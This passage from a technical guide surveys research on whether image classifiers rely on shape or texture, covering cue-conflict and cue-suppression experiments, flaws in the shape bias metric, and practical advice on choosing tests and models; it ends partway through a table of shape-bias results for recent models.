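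The same tables can be used to scramble a picture by generating a new one with matching Gram matrices. The new picture keeps details such as an animal's fur and eyes but loses their arrangement. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) reports that the convolutional network VGG-16 still classified 79.4% of such pictures correctly, compared with 90.1% of the originals. People find the scrambled pictures much harder. This kind of scrambling does not work with some deeper networks, including ResNets, so the result may be partly specific to VGG-16.

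Brendel and Bethge also built a network that cannot use global shape. A BagNet is a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with most of its 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters, so that no unit responds to more than a small square patch of the picture, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The BagNet computes a score for every class from each patch, averages the scores over all patches, and outputs the class with the highest average. The position of a patch makes no difference, so a picture of five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a picture of a bicycle.

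Geirhos and colleagues measured the top-five accuracy of BagNets on ImageNet, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five highest scores. BagNets with the three patch sizes reached 70.0%, 80.3% and 86.4%, against 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A model can evidently reach most of a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without any information about how the parts of an object fit together.

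BagNets are not pure texture classifiers, because a patch 33 pixels wide can contain local shape, such as a beak or an eye. They can also use patches that contain neither the object's texture nor its shape. For example, they often recognise the tench, a large fish, by the fingers of the angler holding it.

Ordinary networks may not work the same way as BagNets. Brendel and Bethge tested this by masking image patches one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the separate drops in the class score add up exactly to the joint drop, as long as the patches are far enough apart. VGG-16 came close to this for patches more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated more, so they combine information over longer distances.

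### Figurines, outlines and silhouettes

If a network relies on texture, it should fail when the texture is missing or wrong. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tried this on two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, with pictures that people name easily. The results for VGG-19, the better of the two, were:

| Pictures | Number | Highest score correct | Correct class in top five |
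|---|---|---|---|
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| Outline drawings | 40 | 0 | 2 |
| Black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 |

VGG-19 labelled a glass polar bear "can opener" and a glass fox "chain". Its results on the silhouettes show that it could make some use of shape, but their colour also affected its answers. When the same 40 silhouettes were white on black, the correct class was in the top five for only 7 of them. When they were red on white, it was in the top five for only 9, and the model labelled the cannon "fire engine".

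Baker and colleagues then asked what kind of shape the network was using. They took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had classified correctly, cut them into parts and rearranged the parts. The correct class stayed in the network's top five predictions for five of the six. People who saw each picture for one second named 23% of the rearranged objects and 97% of intact ones. When the experimenters instead altered the small details of the outline but kept the overall form, the network failed and people had no difficulty.

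Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks use local shape and have no access to global shape. The claim about local shape is well supported, but the claim about global shape is too strong for a test with six pictures, particularly since the correct class had on average more than twice the probability when the parts were in their proper places.

### The cue-conflict experiment

A network trained on photographs may fail on outlines and figurines because the whole picture is unfamiliar, rather than because it does not use shape. Its training set contains almost no line drawings, for example. Geirhos and colleagues wanted pictures that looked more like photographs and combined the shape of one class with the texture of another.

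They made them with style transfer, a method that repaints one picture in the texture of another. To give a cat an elephant's skin, the method runs both pictures through a pretrained network and then adjusts the pixels of a third picture, x, in many small steps to reduce

α·‖F(x) − F(cat)‖² + β·‖G(x) − G(elephant)‖²

F is the list of filter outputs at every position, and G is the Gram matrix, usually taken from several layers. The first term keeps the outlines of the cat in place, and the second fills the whole picture, including the background, with the local patterns of elephant skin. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms. A standard ResNet-50 gave the resulting picture a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and its three most likely answers included no kind of cat.

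The full set used sixteen classes: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). For each class, the experimenters collected ten photographs on a white background and three pictures of its texture. The texture was skin or fur for animals, and for an object such as a bottle it was many bottles together. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of shape and texture, for a total of 1,280. In 80 of these, both cues came from the same class, which leaves 1,200 with conflicting cues.

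Ten participants each classified all 1,280 images in a laboratory, for a total of 12,800 trials. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and the participant then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen icons. The experimenters asked participants to identify the object they saw, told them there was no right or wrong answer, and did not mention shape or texture. The study's often-quoted totals of 48,560 trials and 97 participants cover nine experiments.

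All the networks had been trained on ImageNet. The experimenters converted each network's answer to one of the same sixteen classes, so "tabby cat", for example, counted as "cat". The table shows the shape bias, which is the share of shape answers among those that matched either cue. The last column gives scores that Geirhos and colleagues later published for versions of the networks in PyTorch, a different software library. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports these scores.

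| | Shape bias, 2018 | PyTorch versions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 25.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 9.2% |

All four networks followed texture more often than shape, while people almost always followed shape. Differences in software are far too small to explain this gap. The ranking of the networks is less certain, since AlexNet's score fell by over 17 points when a different trained copy was used. ResNet-50's score did not change because the original study already used a PyTorch model.

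Geirhos and colleagues found a similar preference for texture in deeper, wider and more compact networks, and in one trained on a different set of photographs. Training a ResNet-50 on stylised pictures raised its shape bias to 81%, so the preference is not built into the architecture. In another control, they cut textures out in the shape of an object and left the background white. People still classified the images by shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker.

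Ten other people saw the same images with instructions to ignore the shape and name the texture. Hermann and colleagues report that they were right 14.2% of the time, when guessing would give 6.25%. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that people find it hard to ignore shape. But people may also be unable to recognise many of the textures once they cover another object. If so, the 95.9% figure for humans partly measures what they could recognise rather than what they preferred.

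A more recent experiment favours the second reading, at least in part. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, had 88 people classify images from the same set and measured how far they agreed. Agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, go further and reject the conclusion about networks, arguing that forcing a choice between conflicting cues confounds the result.

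### Shape bias and answers that match neither cue

Shape bias has become the usual measure of reliance on texture. As a formula:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of images for which the answer matches the shape, and N_texture the number for which it matches the texture. An answer that matches neither, such as "clock" for the cat in elephant skin, drops out of the calculation. Here are invented counts for three models on the 1,200 images:

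| Model | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 180 | 300 | 80% |
| B | 72 | 18 | 1,110 | 80% |
| Random guessing | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 50% |

Models A and B have the same shape bias, but A's answer matches the shape in 60% of the images and B's in only 6%, which is slightly worse than guessing among the sixteen classes. A program that picks a class at random gets a shape bias of 50%, higher than any network in the 2018 experiment. A high or middling score therefore means little without the number of answers that matched either cue.

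Published results show that this is a practical problem. Hermann and colleagues reported the raw rates for networks they trained. Subtracting these rates from the total gives the column for answers that match neither cue.

| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 16.4% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| VGG-16 | 7.6% | 60.1% | 32.3% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 48.4% | 39.9% | 19.5% |
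| Inception-ResNet v2 | 15.1% | 50.2% | 34.7% | 23.1% |

Each score leaves out the answers that matched neither cue, which make up between 32% and 42% of the total. The share is smaller for people. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports that the ten observers named the shape in 62% to 86% of their answers, with an average of 78%. Together with a shape bias of 95.9%, this average implies that roughly a fifth of the human answers matched neither cue.

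In a more extreme case, Baker and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, and let VGG-19 choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its answer matched the shape 5 times, the texture 4 times and neither 31 times. The formula gives a shape bias of 56% (5 of 9), which would make VGG-19 a shape-based classifier. A follow-up from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the experiment as showing that the networks relied on texture. The counts support neither description. However, VGG-19 gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals.

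Shape bias can also rise when a model gets no better at recognising shapes. If a model goes from 240 shape and 560 texture answers to 200 of each, its shape bias rises from 30% to 50% even though it recognises fewer shapes. When Kim and colleagues compressed ResNets by storing their numbers with fewer bits, from 32 down to 2, shape bias rose while ImageNet accuracy fell. A badly damaged network guesses more, and guessing moves a low shape bias towards 50%, so guessing alone may explain the rise.

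Kim and colleagues propose scoring the two cues separately. For each image, they rank all the classes by the model's score and find the rank r of the correct one. The model's sensitivity to a cue is the average of 1/r, so a correct class in second place counts ½. By this measure, the compressed networks became less sensitive to both cues. Adversarial training made networks no more sensitive to either cue, although it had raised shape bias on the 2018 images by more than some methods designed to promote shape. The change of formula accounts for only part of the disagreement, because Kim and colleagues also used new images that show one cue at a time.

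Even a high shape bias with good raw accuracy does not mean that a model sees as people do. *Beyond accuracy* measures whether two observers succeed and fail on the same images, using

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often they are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is how often this would happen by chance. Take a person who names the shape 78% of the time and a network that does so 18% of the time. By chance they would agree on 0.78 × 0.18 + 0.22 × 0.82, or 32% of images. A network with a shape bias of 21.4% had a κ of 0.068 with people, which corresponds here to agreement on about 37%. For a network with a shape bias of 81.4%, κ was still only 0.195.

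A network with a low shape bias can still have information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of the hidden layers and recovered more shape information than the networks' answers reflected. The test measures which cue decides the answer, and an engineer may be able to change which cue does so by retraining the last layer.

### Running the test

The 2018 images are still widely used. The model-vs-human software package downloads them automatically and computes the shape bias. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026), for example, relies on this package. The procedure for an ImageNet classifier is as follows.

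1. **Test the source pictures first.** Run the model on the unmodified objects and textures. If it cannot recognise elephant skin on its own, its answer to a cat in elephant skin reveals little about which cue it prefers. The original selection guaranteed this only for the four networks of 2018.
2. **Exclude the 80 images without a conflict.** If someone counts them as shape answers by mistake, and the model gets them all right, the ResNet-50 in the table above goes from 19.5% to about 27%. Do not exclude images because the model's answer matches neither cue, since these belong in the raw rates.
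3. **Map the 1,000 classes to 16 and state the rule.** Hermann and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to each broad class, while *Beyond accuracy* averages them. The choice can change the answer. Suppose a model gives 100 dog breeds 0.3% each and two kinds of elephant 10% each. Adding makes the answer "dog", by 30% to 20%, and averaging makes it "elephant", by 10% to 0.3%. To compare a new model with published scores, use the rule behind those scores.
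4. **Check how often the model's first choice lies outside the sixteen classes.** The mapping ignores such answers and promotes the best of the rest. Averaged over many ImageNet networks, Kim and colleagues found 4% shape and 21% texture matches when all classes counted, but 20% and 30% when they restricted the choice. Dividing these averages gives a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.
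5. **Report the counts beside the ratio.** The minimum is the percentage of answers that match the shape, the texture and neither, with the number of images. For model A in the invented example, the standard error of the shape bias is about 1.3 percentage points, and for model B about 4.2. Both figures are too small, because the images reuse the same 160 objects and 48 textures.
6. **Say how you averaged.** *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the scores for the separate classes, which can differ from the score for all images pooled. Results for each class are worth printing anyway, given how differently VGG-19 treated animals and manufactured objects.

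The report should also specify the exact model checkpoint, the image preprocessing, and whether the texture covers the background. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that shape bias rose in every model tested as the background texture became fainter, in line with the masking results of Wolff and Wolff. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tests models that answer in text by pairing the same images with questions or caption requests, so the prompt wording is part of the method.

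The sixteen classes include neither horses nor cows, so anyone testing a horse-or-cow classifier has to make new images, by style transfer or by filling silhouettes with coat patterns. When the classifier can only answer "horse" or "cow", its answer to a horse shape with a cow's coat always matches one of the cues. No answer can count as "neither", so a model that guesses looks like one that weighs shape and texture equally. Accuracy on the source pictures helps to tell these apart, because a model that cannot identify the original horse or the original coat pattern is probably guessing.

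## Measuring reliance by removing one cue at a time

Cue suppression directly measures how well a classifier does when one cue is missing, as with the wet horse whose coat can't be made out. Researchers weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and record how much accuracy falls. The conflict test only shows which cue the classifier follows when shape and texture point to different classes.

Cue-conflict and cue-removal tests can give opposite results for the same network. Suppose a clear coat moves the score by 3 points towards its class and a clear outline moves it by 2. The network will choose the coat's class on every conflict image, so its shape bias is 0%. But if an experimenter removes either cue from an ordinary image, the other is enough to produce the right answer. The network therefore doesn't need texture to be accurate, even though it classifies by texture whenever the two cues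 conflict.

### Faults in the conflict images

Burgert and colleagues' main objection to the 2018 experiment is based on this difference between preference and reliance. They also criticise its design. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with texture, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat painted in chair texture may be responding to parts of chairs. The texture also fills the background, and masking the background tripled the shape bias of a ResNet-50 in Wolff and Wolff's test.

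Another fault affects only the human results. Participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues did not repeat the conflict test with written labels, so the size of any such bias is unknown.

Kim and colleagues tested for leakage between the cues by comparing how well networks recognised each class from the shape cue in the conflict images, from silhouettes and from edge drawings. Accuracy on the shape cue was correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but hardly with accuracy on silhouettes, so "shape" in these images mostly means local edges. Accuracy on the texture cue was also correlated with accuracy on the pure shape pictures, so the texture cue contains some shape. In some images one cue hides the other. For example, a keyboard covered in elephant skin no longer looks like a keyboard.

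Their remedy is a new set of 6,000 images in twenty broad classes. People recognise ten of these mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each image shows only one cue. Agreement between human observers was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, up from 0.73 and 0.29 on the 2018 images. Convolutional networks choosing among all the ImageNet classes got 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures right, up from 4% and 21%. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the 2018 images and 0.49 on the new ones. This measure is the network's sensitivity to texture as a share of its sensitivity to both cues.

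The new images are clearly easier to recognise, but the 0.49 does not show which cue the network would use for an animal. The shape score comes from clocks and the texture score from strawberries, so the network never has to choose between an animal's outline and its coat.

Even so, the 2018 experiment was right that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet choose the texture class on these images far more often than people do. Other researchers have reproduced this with their own networks, and the silhouette icons cannot explain how the networks behaved. The percentages are much less reliable because they depend on how the images were designed. The experiment also did not show that networks need texture more than shape to recognise ordinary photographs, although people often cite it for that claim.

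### How suppression works

Burgert and colleagues started with 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of sixteen everyday classes. Most were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence. They made four altered versions of each photograph:

- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Pixels that are close by and similar in colour count most. Within a patch of fur the filter blends the hairs together, but at the animal's edge the pixels on the far side have a different colour and count for little, so the outline stays fairly sharp.
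- To destroy global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the nine tiles. Each tile is about 75 pixels wide, enough to hold an ear or a wheel.
- To destroy local shape as well, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid. These tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts go through many of the parts.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 0.2 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise. They chose from sixteen written class names or pressed a "not clear" button. The experimenters added up each network's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes within the right broad class and counted the answer as correct if the total exceeded 0.5.

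The measure is relative accuracy, meaning accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. When datasets have different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues correct for guessing:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance)

This correction makes a large difference for a classifier with few classes. If a horse-or-cow classifier falls from 95% to 60% accuracy, the plain ratio is 63%, but the corrected ratio is 22% because guessing alone would give 50% accuracy.

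The table shows the plain ratios for the sixteen-class test. The older ResNet-50 had basic training, and the newer one has the same architecture but was trained with a modern recipe. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network from 2022, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers. The CLIP model here is also a transformer, trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

| | Global shape destroyed | Local shape destroyed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
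|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, older training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| Swin | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

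Shuffling the small tiles reduced accuracy the most in every row. People lost about a quarter of their accuracy and the older ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters, while weakening texture reduced that network's accuracy by only a fifth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that older convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. A ResNet-50 lost more accuracy from local shuffling than from the texture filter in 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, spider's web and stone wall, all of which a person could probably name from a small piece of surface.

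The two ResNet-50s differ only in training, so the architecture does not force this reliance on local shape. However, the modern training recipe blanks out rectangles and pastes in pieces of other pictures, which resembles tile shuffling. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that a network may do better on a suppression test because its training included something similar.

The experiments also removed two cues at once, which helps because a network that loses one cue can fall back on another. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and very low when only colour remained.

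### Whether the filters are equally strong

Tile shuffling also adds straight edges that were not in the original image. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues laid the grid lines from a shuffled picture over the original. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the older ResNet-50's score to 54.0%, while shuffling reduced it to 6.9%. The lines account for about half of the loss, although they also interrupt some of the object's outlines. For ConvNeXtV2, a later version of ConvNeXt, the figures were 91.1% and 34.7%, so the lines did much less harm. Some of the older network's apparent need for local shape is probably sensitivity to the added edges.

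A more serious problem is that the filters differ in strength. In Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, a bilateral filter at nearly the same setting left about half of the fine variation in the pictures. The 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape score.

The horse and cow example shows that a weak filter can mislead. If a filter halves the coat's contribution to the texture reading, from 4c to 2c, and leaves the noise unchanged, a classifier that uses only the coat is still right 93% of the time, down from 95%. Because it retains 98% of its original accuracy, an engineer would wrongly conclude that it hardly uses the coat. Even if the filter removes three quarters of the coat signal, the classifier retains 85% of its original accuracy.

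Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the filters on a common scale. They describe each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and compute J, the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within classes. Their index of damage is

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

An index of 0 means that the classes are as easy to separate as before. If J falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from Gaussian blur (which weakens texture) than from warping the picture (which distorts shape). This reverses the conclusion of Burgert and colleagues.

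The reversal is harder to interpret than it looks because Jiang and colleagues changed the filter as well as the scale. Warping bends an outline but keeps neighbouring parts together, whereas shuffling small tiles cuts the parts up. A network that relies on local shape could therefore do well on warped images and fail on shuffled ones. The index also depends on which measurements they chose. They fitted it to the same 800 pictures whose damage it then measures, which probably makes the originals look unusually easy to separate. Three other measures of separability gave broadly similar trends, but these do not address the change of filter.

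Whether older networks rely more on texture or local shape is still unsettled. Comparing different networks under the same filter is much safer, because every network receives the same damaged pictures. In both studies, the transformers tested generally held up better than older convolutional networks.

Suppression results can also contradict the conflict test on whether a repair worked. Training on stylised pictures raised shape bias to 81% in the 2018 study. *The Shape of Events* (2026) applied tile shuffling to a network trained this way, and the network's accuracy fell about as fast as an ordinary network's when the tiles got smaller. If it had come to depend on the large-scale arrangement of the object, shuffling should have reduced its accuracy more. A higher shape bias may therefore come from greater use of local outlines, or only from less use of texture.

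### Pigs, foxes and the other classes

How much a network relies on a cue also depends on which classes it has to tell apart. In *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) trained networks on two tasks. One was to tell pigs from cats, dogs and lions, which are all hairy. The other was to tell pigs from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions, which the experimenters treated as having little hair. Hair should therefore help to identify a pig only in the second task.

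After training, they smoothed the pigs' texture with a filter that preserves edges and left the other animals unchanged. Their measure, 1 − (A_original − A_altered)/A_original, simplifies to A_altered/A_original, the ratio that Burgert and colleagues use. Recognition of pigs fell more in the second task for both network types they tested (ResNet and DenseNet).

In two pairs of tasks, reliance on shape depended on which animals the classifier had to tell apart. Blurring a fox's outline hurt classification more when the alternatives were rabbits, horses and bears than when they were huskies, wolves and golden retrievers, whose shapes are close to a fox's. In distinguishing lions from cheetahs, tigers and cats, texture mattered more than shape. When the alternatives were bears, rabbits and monkeys, shape mattered more with slight blurring, but texture mattered more with heavy blurring. Dai and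 colleagues attribute this reversal to the filter creating new edges around the old ones.

The study is small, with four classes per task, and it reports most of its results as curves. The pig result may also partly reflect a conflict between cues, because smoothing a pig in the second task both removes a cue and makes the pig look like the smooth-skinned alternatives. On either reading, the same change to the same animal has different effects depending on the other classes in the task. A shape bias measured on the sixteen standard classes may therefore be a poor guide to which cue a classifier for horses and cows uses, and adding a class such as donkeys could change that cue.

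### Searching for a cue nobody suspected

The tests so far require the experimenter to choose a cue first, but Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for shortcuts without choosing one in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies carrying gradual changes such as shading and high frequencies carrying fine detail such as hairs. For each class, the researchers removed one frequency at a time from the test pictures and recorded how much the network's loss rose. They kept the 5% of frequencies whose removal raised the loss most and called the result a dominant frequency map. They then filtered the test pictures of every class to keep only the frequencies in that map.

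If the network still recognises the class, those few frequencies are enough to identify it. If the network also assigns pictures of other classes to that class, the frequencies are probably a shortcut. A ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes recognised 80% of zebras in pictures filtered with the zebra map, down from 96% in the full pictures. It also classified 12% of the filtered pictures of other classes as zebras, up from 0.2%. It labelled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra" with high confidence.

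Wang and colleagues then tested the network on 70 images of horses, including paintings, sketches and toys, and counted "zebra" as the correct answer because the body shapes are so similar. The network answered "zebra" for two of them, or 3%, compared with an average accuracy of 37% across all ten classes in the test set. The researchers take this as evidence that the network had not learned the zebra's shape. That is likely, but the scoring is odd, because stripes are the most obvious difference between the two animals and a useful zebra classifier should reject horses. The zebra-print clothes are a better example of a harmful shortcut, though there was only one such picture.

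The same method found shortcuts based on shape. Training the network on stylised pictures almost eliminated the zebra shortcut, but a new one appeared for Siamese cats. With only 5% of the frequencies, the network recognised 98% of the cats but also classified 55% of the other pictures as Siamese cats. Pictures filtered this heavily are very unlike the training data, so some of these errors may only mean that "Siamese cat" was the network's default answer for strange inputs.

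### Textures that trigger a label

In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) instead tested texture alone. They showed ImageNet networks 362,880 computer-generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "braided" and "fluffy". A ResNet-50 assigned more than 25,000 of them, about 7%, to an object class with close to 100% confidence. Some of the associations make sense, such as a waffled pattern with waffle irons, but others, such as paisley with aprons, come from what happened to be in the training photographs.

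Their score for the link between a texture t and an object class o is

TAV = P(o | t) · (1 − H_t) · P(t | o) · (1 − H_o)

P(o | t) is the share of pictures of texture t that the network assigns to object o. P(t | o) is the share of texture pictures assigned to o that show t. The entropies H_t and H_o are large when the answers are spread over many classes. The score is therefore high only when the network assigns most pictures of a texture to one object and assigns few other textures to that object.

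The researchers then used these associations to identify textures in real photographs. Networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on photographs with the most common texture for their class than on the rest. In ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify with confidence, over 90% of the images had a texture that did not match their true class.

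These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method infers a photograph's texture from the network's own output. It picks the texture whose class probabilities are closest to the photograph's. If the network mistakes a cat for a honeycomb, its output is similar to that for honeycomb textures, so the method assigns the photograph a honeycomb texture whatever the cat looks like. Errors and mismatched textures would then occur together even in a network that used only shape. As a partial check, ten graduate students chose the best of four textures for photographs from the ordinary ImageNet test images. They agreed with the method 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but 13% for "cobwebbed". The experiment with texture pictures alone avoids this circularity and shows that texture can be enough for a confident answer.

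Hoak and colleagues point out that not every association of this kind is a fault. The waffled pattern distinguishes a waffle from a pancake, so a classifier should use it. But a classifier shouldn't rely on paisley to recognize an apron, since an apron need not have it.

### When texture is the signal

In some fields, shape is not the signal. Burgert and colleagues applied their filters to ResNet-50s trained on fifteen datasets, five each of ordinary photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. For the networks trained on ordinary photographs, tile shuffling reduced performance more than any other filter did. Removing colour greatly reduced the performance of most medical networks, though not of one trained on chest X-rays, which are already grey. The satellite and aerial networks relied on texture more than the other two groups did, which makes sense because classes such as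 farmland and residential areas have no characteristic outline.

These results show which cues networks use, but not whether they should use them. If a network classifies tissue samples less accurately in greyscale, it could have been relying on colour differences caused by the disease or by the way one laboratory stains its slides. Distinguishing between the two requires a different experiment.

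Qiu, Kan and colleagues, in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, came closer by training separate networks on each cue alone. They took 64 classes of animals and 64 of man-made objects from ImageNet. They reduced the pictures to edges or similar outline maps to isolate shape, and cut them into tiles and shuffled the tiles to isolate texture. They tested each network on new pictures in the same form, and on versions corrupted by effects such as noise, blur and weather.

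| Classes | Shape only | Texture only | Shape only, corrupted | Texture only, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 69% | 74% | 25% | 28% |
| Artefacts | 71% | 62% | 34% | 19% |

Texture was slightly more useful than shape for animals, and shape was clearly more useful for artefacts. Shuffled tiles can still contain an eye or an ear, so local shape may account for some of texture's advantage with animals. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the assumption that a good animal classifier should ignore coats.

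Qiu and colleagues also found that a network trained to rely on shape handled some corruptions worse than one trained to rely on texture. They trained the first with extra outline pictures and the second with extra shuffled pictures. The shape-trained network did better on average over fifteen kinds of corruption, scoring 45.6% against 41.3%. But the texture-trained network did better on every kind of blur and on elastic distortion, which stretches the picture locally. Under zoom blur, it scored 50.8% against 44.2%.

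They conclude that each category has an intrinsically more useful cue, because the results barely changed when they trained on animals and artefacts together. This appears to contradict the pig tasks, but all 64 animal classes were present in both of their set-ups, so an animal's closest competitors stayed the same. Adding chairs and cups does little to change what separates one animal from another, so their experiment could not have detected the effect that Dai and colleagues found by swapping cats for walruses.

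When texture is the signal, the shortcut may be coarser variation, such as shading. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tissue samples, textiles, types of ground and the detection of AI-generated images. They split each picture into frequencies, removed some from both the training and test pictures, and trained new networks from scratch. Ordinary networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry shading, background and camera effects. Removing these frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10%, so the finer detail was the better cue.

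This shortcut lowers accuracy even on ordinary test images, and lowers it further when conditions change. Fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, reduced the accuracy of the ordinary networks by up to 70%. Removing the lowest frequencies before training recovered up to 40%. Under Gaussian blur, which damages fine detail, the same treatment sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, because the networks now depended on that detail.

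On tissue samples, a ResNet-50 trained this way reached 88% accuracy, up from 84%. A pretrained network more than ten times its size, built for tissue images, reached 90%. Shrinking the pictures increased reliance on the shortcut. For types of ground, the share of accuracy that depended on the single lowest frequency rose from 28% at a width of 224 pixels to 47% at 56. Shrinking pictures to save computing time may therefore strengthen a shortcut. On satellite pictures and galaxies, where both shape and texture matter, removing low frequencies lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% and raised accuracy under corruption by up to 3% to 7%. Şirin and colleagues present the treatment as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a finished repair.

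### Choosing a test

1. Decide which cue should settle the label, and check that it can. Train one small network on outlines and another on shuffled tiles, using the real list of classes, and test both on pictures from places that supplied no training data. If outlines alone cannot separate the classes, making the classifier rely on shape will not help. If the texture network does well only on familiar places, its texture cue is probably spurious.

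2. Pick the test that matches the failure to be avoided.

| Possible failure | Test |
|---|---|
| The coat points to the wrong class, as on a sleek cat | Conflict images |
| The coat is faint or missing, as on a wet horse | Texture suppression |
| A patterned object or background triggers a label | Pictures of the texture with no object |
| Nobody knows which cue the model uses | A frequency map for each class |

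3. Run each filter at several strengths, from barely visible to severe, and use a second filter for the same cue. A single mild setting can miss a classifier that uses only texture. For tile shuffling, include the version with grid lines over an intact picture.

4. Ask a few people to name the altered pictures. If they cannot, a low score for the model reveals little about its reliance on the cue that the filter was meant to remove.

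5. Weaken the cue in all classes at once, and then in one class at a time. If smoothing only the horses turns them into "cows", check whether the smoothed horses have started to look like cows.

6. Report accuracy for each class, corrected for guessing, along with the accuracy on unaltered pictures. Compare models under the same filter. Do not rank the cues within one model unless the filters do comparable damage, and state how this was measured.

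7. If the conflict and suppression tests disagree, keep both results. A model that follows the coat in conflict images but copes without it will probably recognise the wet horse and still get the sleek cat wrong.

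## Choosing an architecture and a pretrained model

Newer pretrained models usually rely on texture much less than the models researchers measured in 2018, and they make fewer errors overall. But their errors are still concentrated in the same kinds of images, and even large models are wrong about twice as often on photographs with unusual surfaces or surroundings as on ordinary ones.

### Shape bias since 2018

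The table gives results on the 2018 conflict images. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues measured the first six models for *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*. The figure for ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights trained on 4 billion pictures, comes from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested the three image generators in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (2023).

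| Model | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22% | 67% |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 45% | 64% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder | 21% | 73% |
| CLIP with a ViT-L/14 encoder | 60% | 84% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B (answers in text) | 59% | 83% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 (answers in text) | 68% | 89% |
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 87% | not given |
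| Parti (image generator) | 92% | not given |
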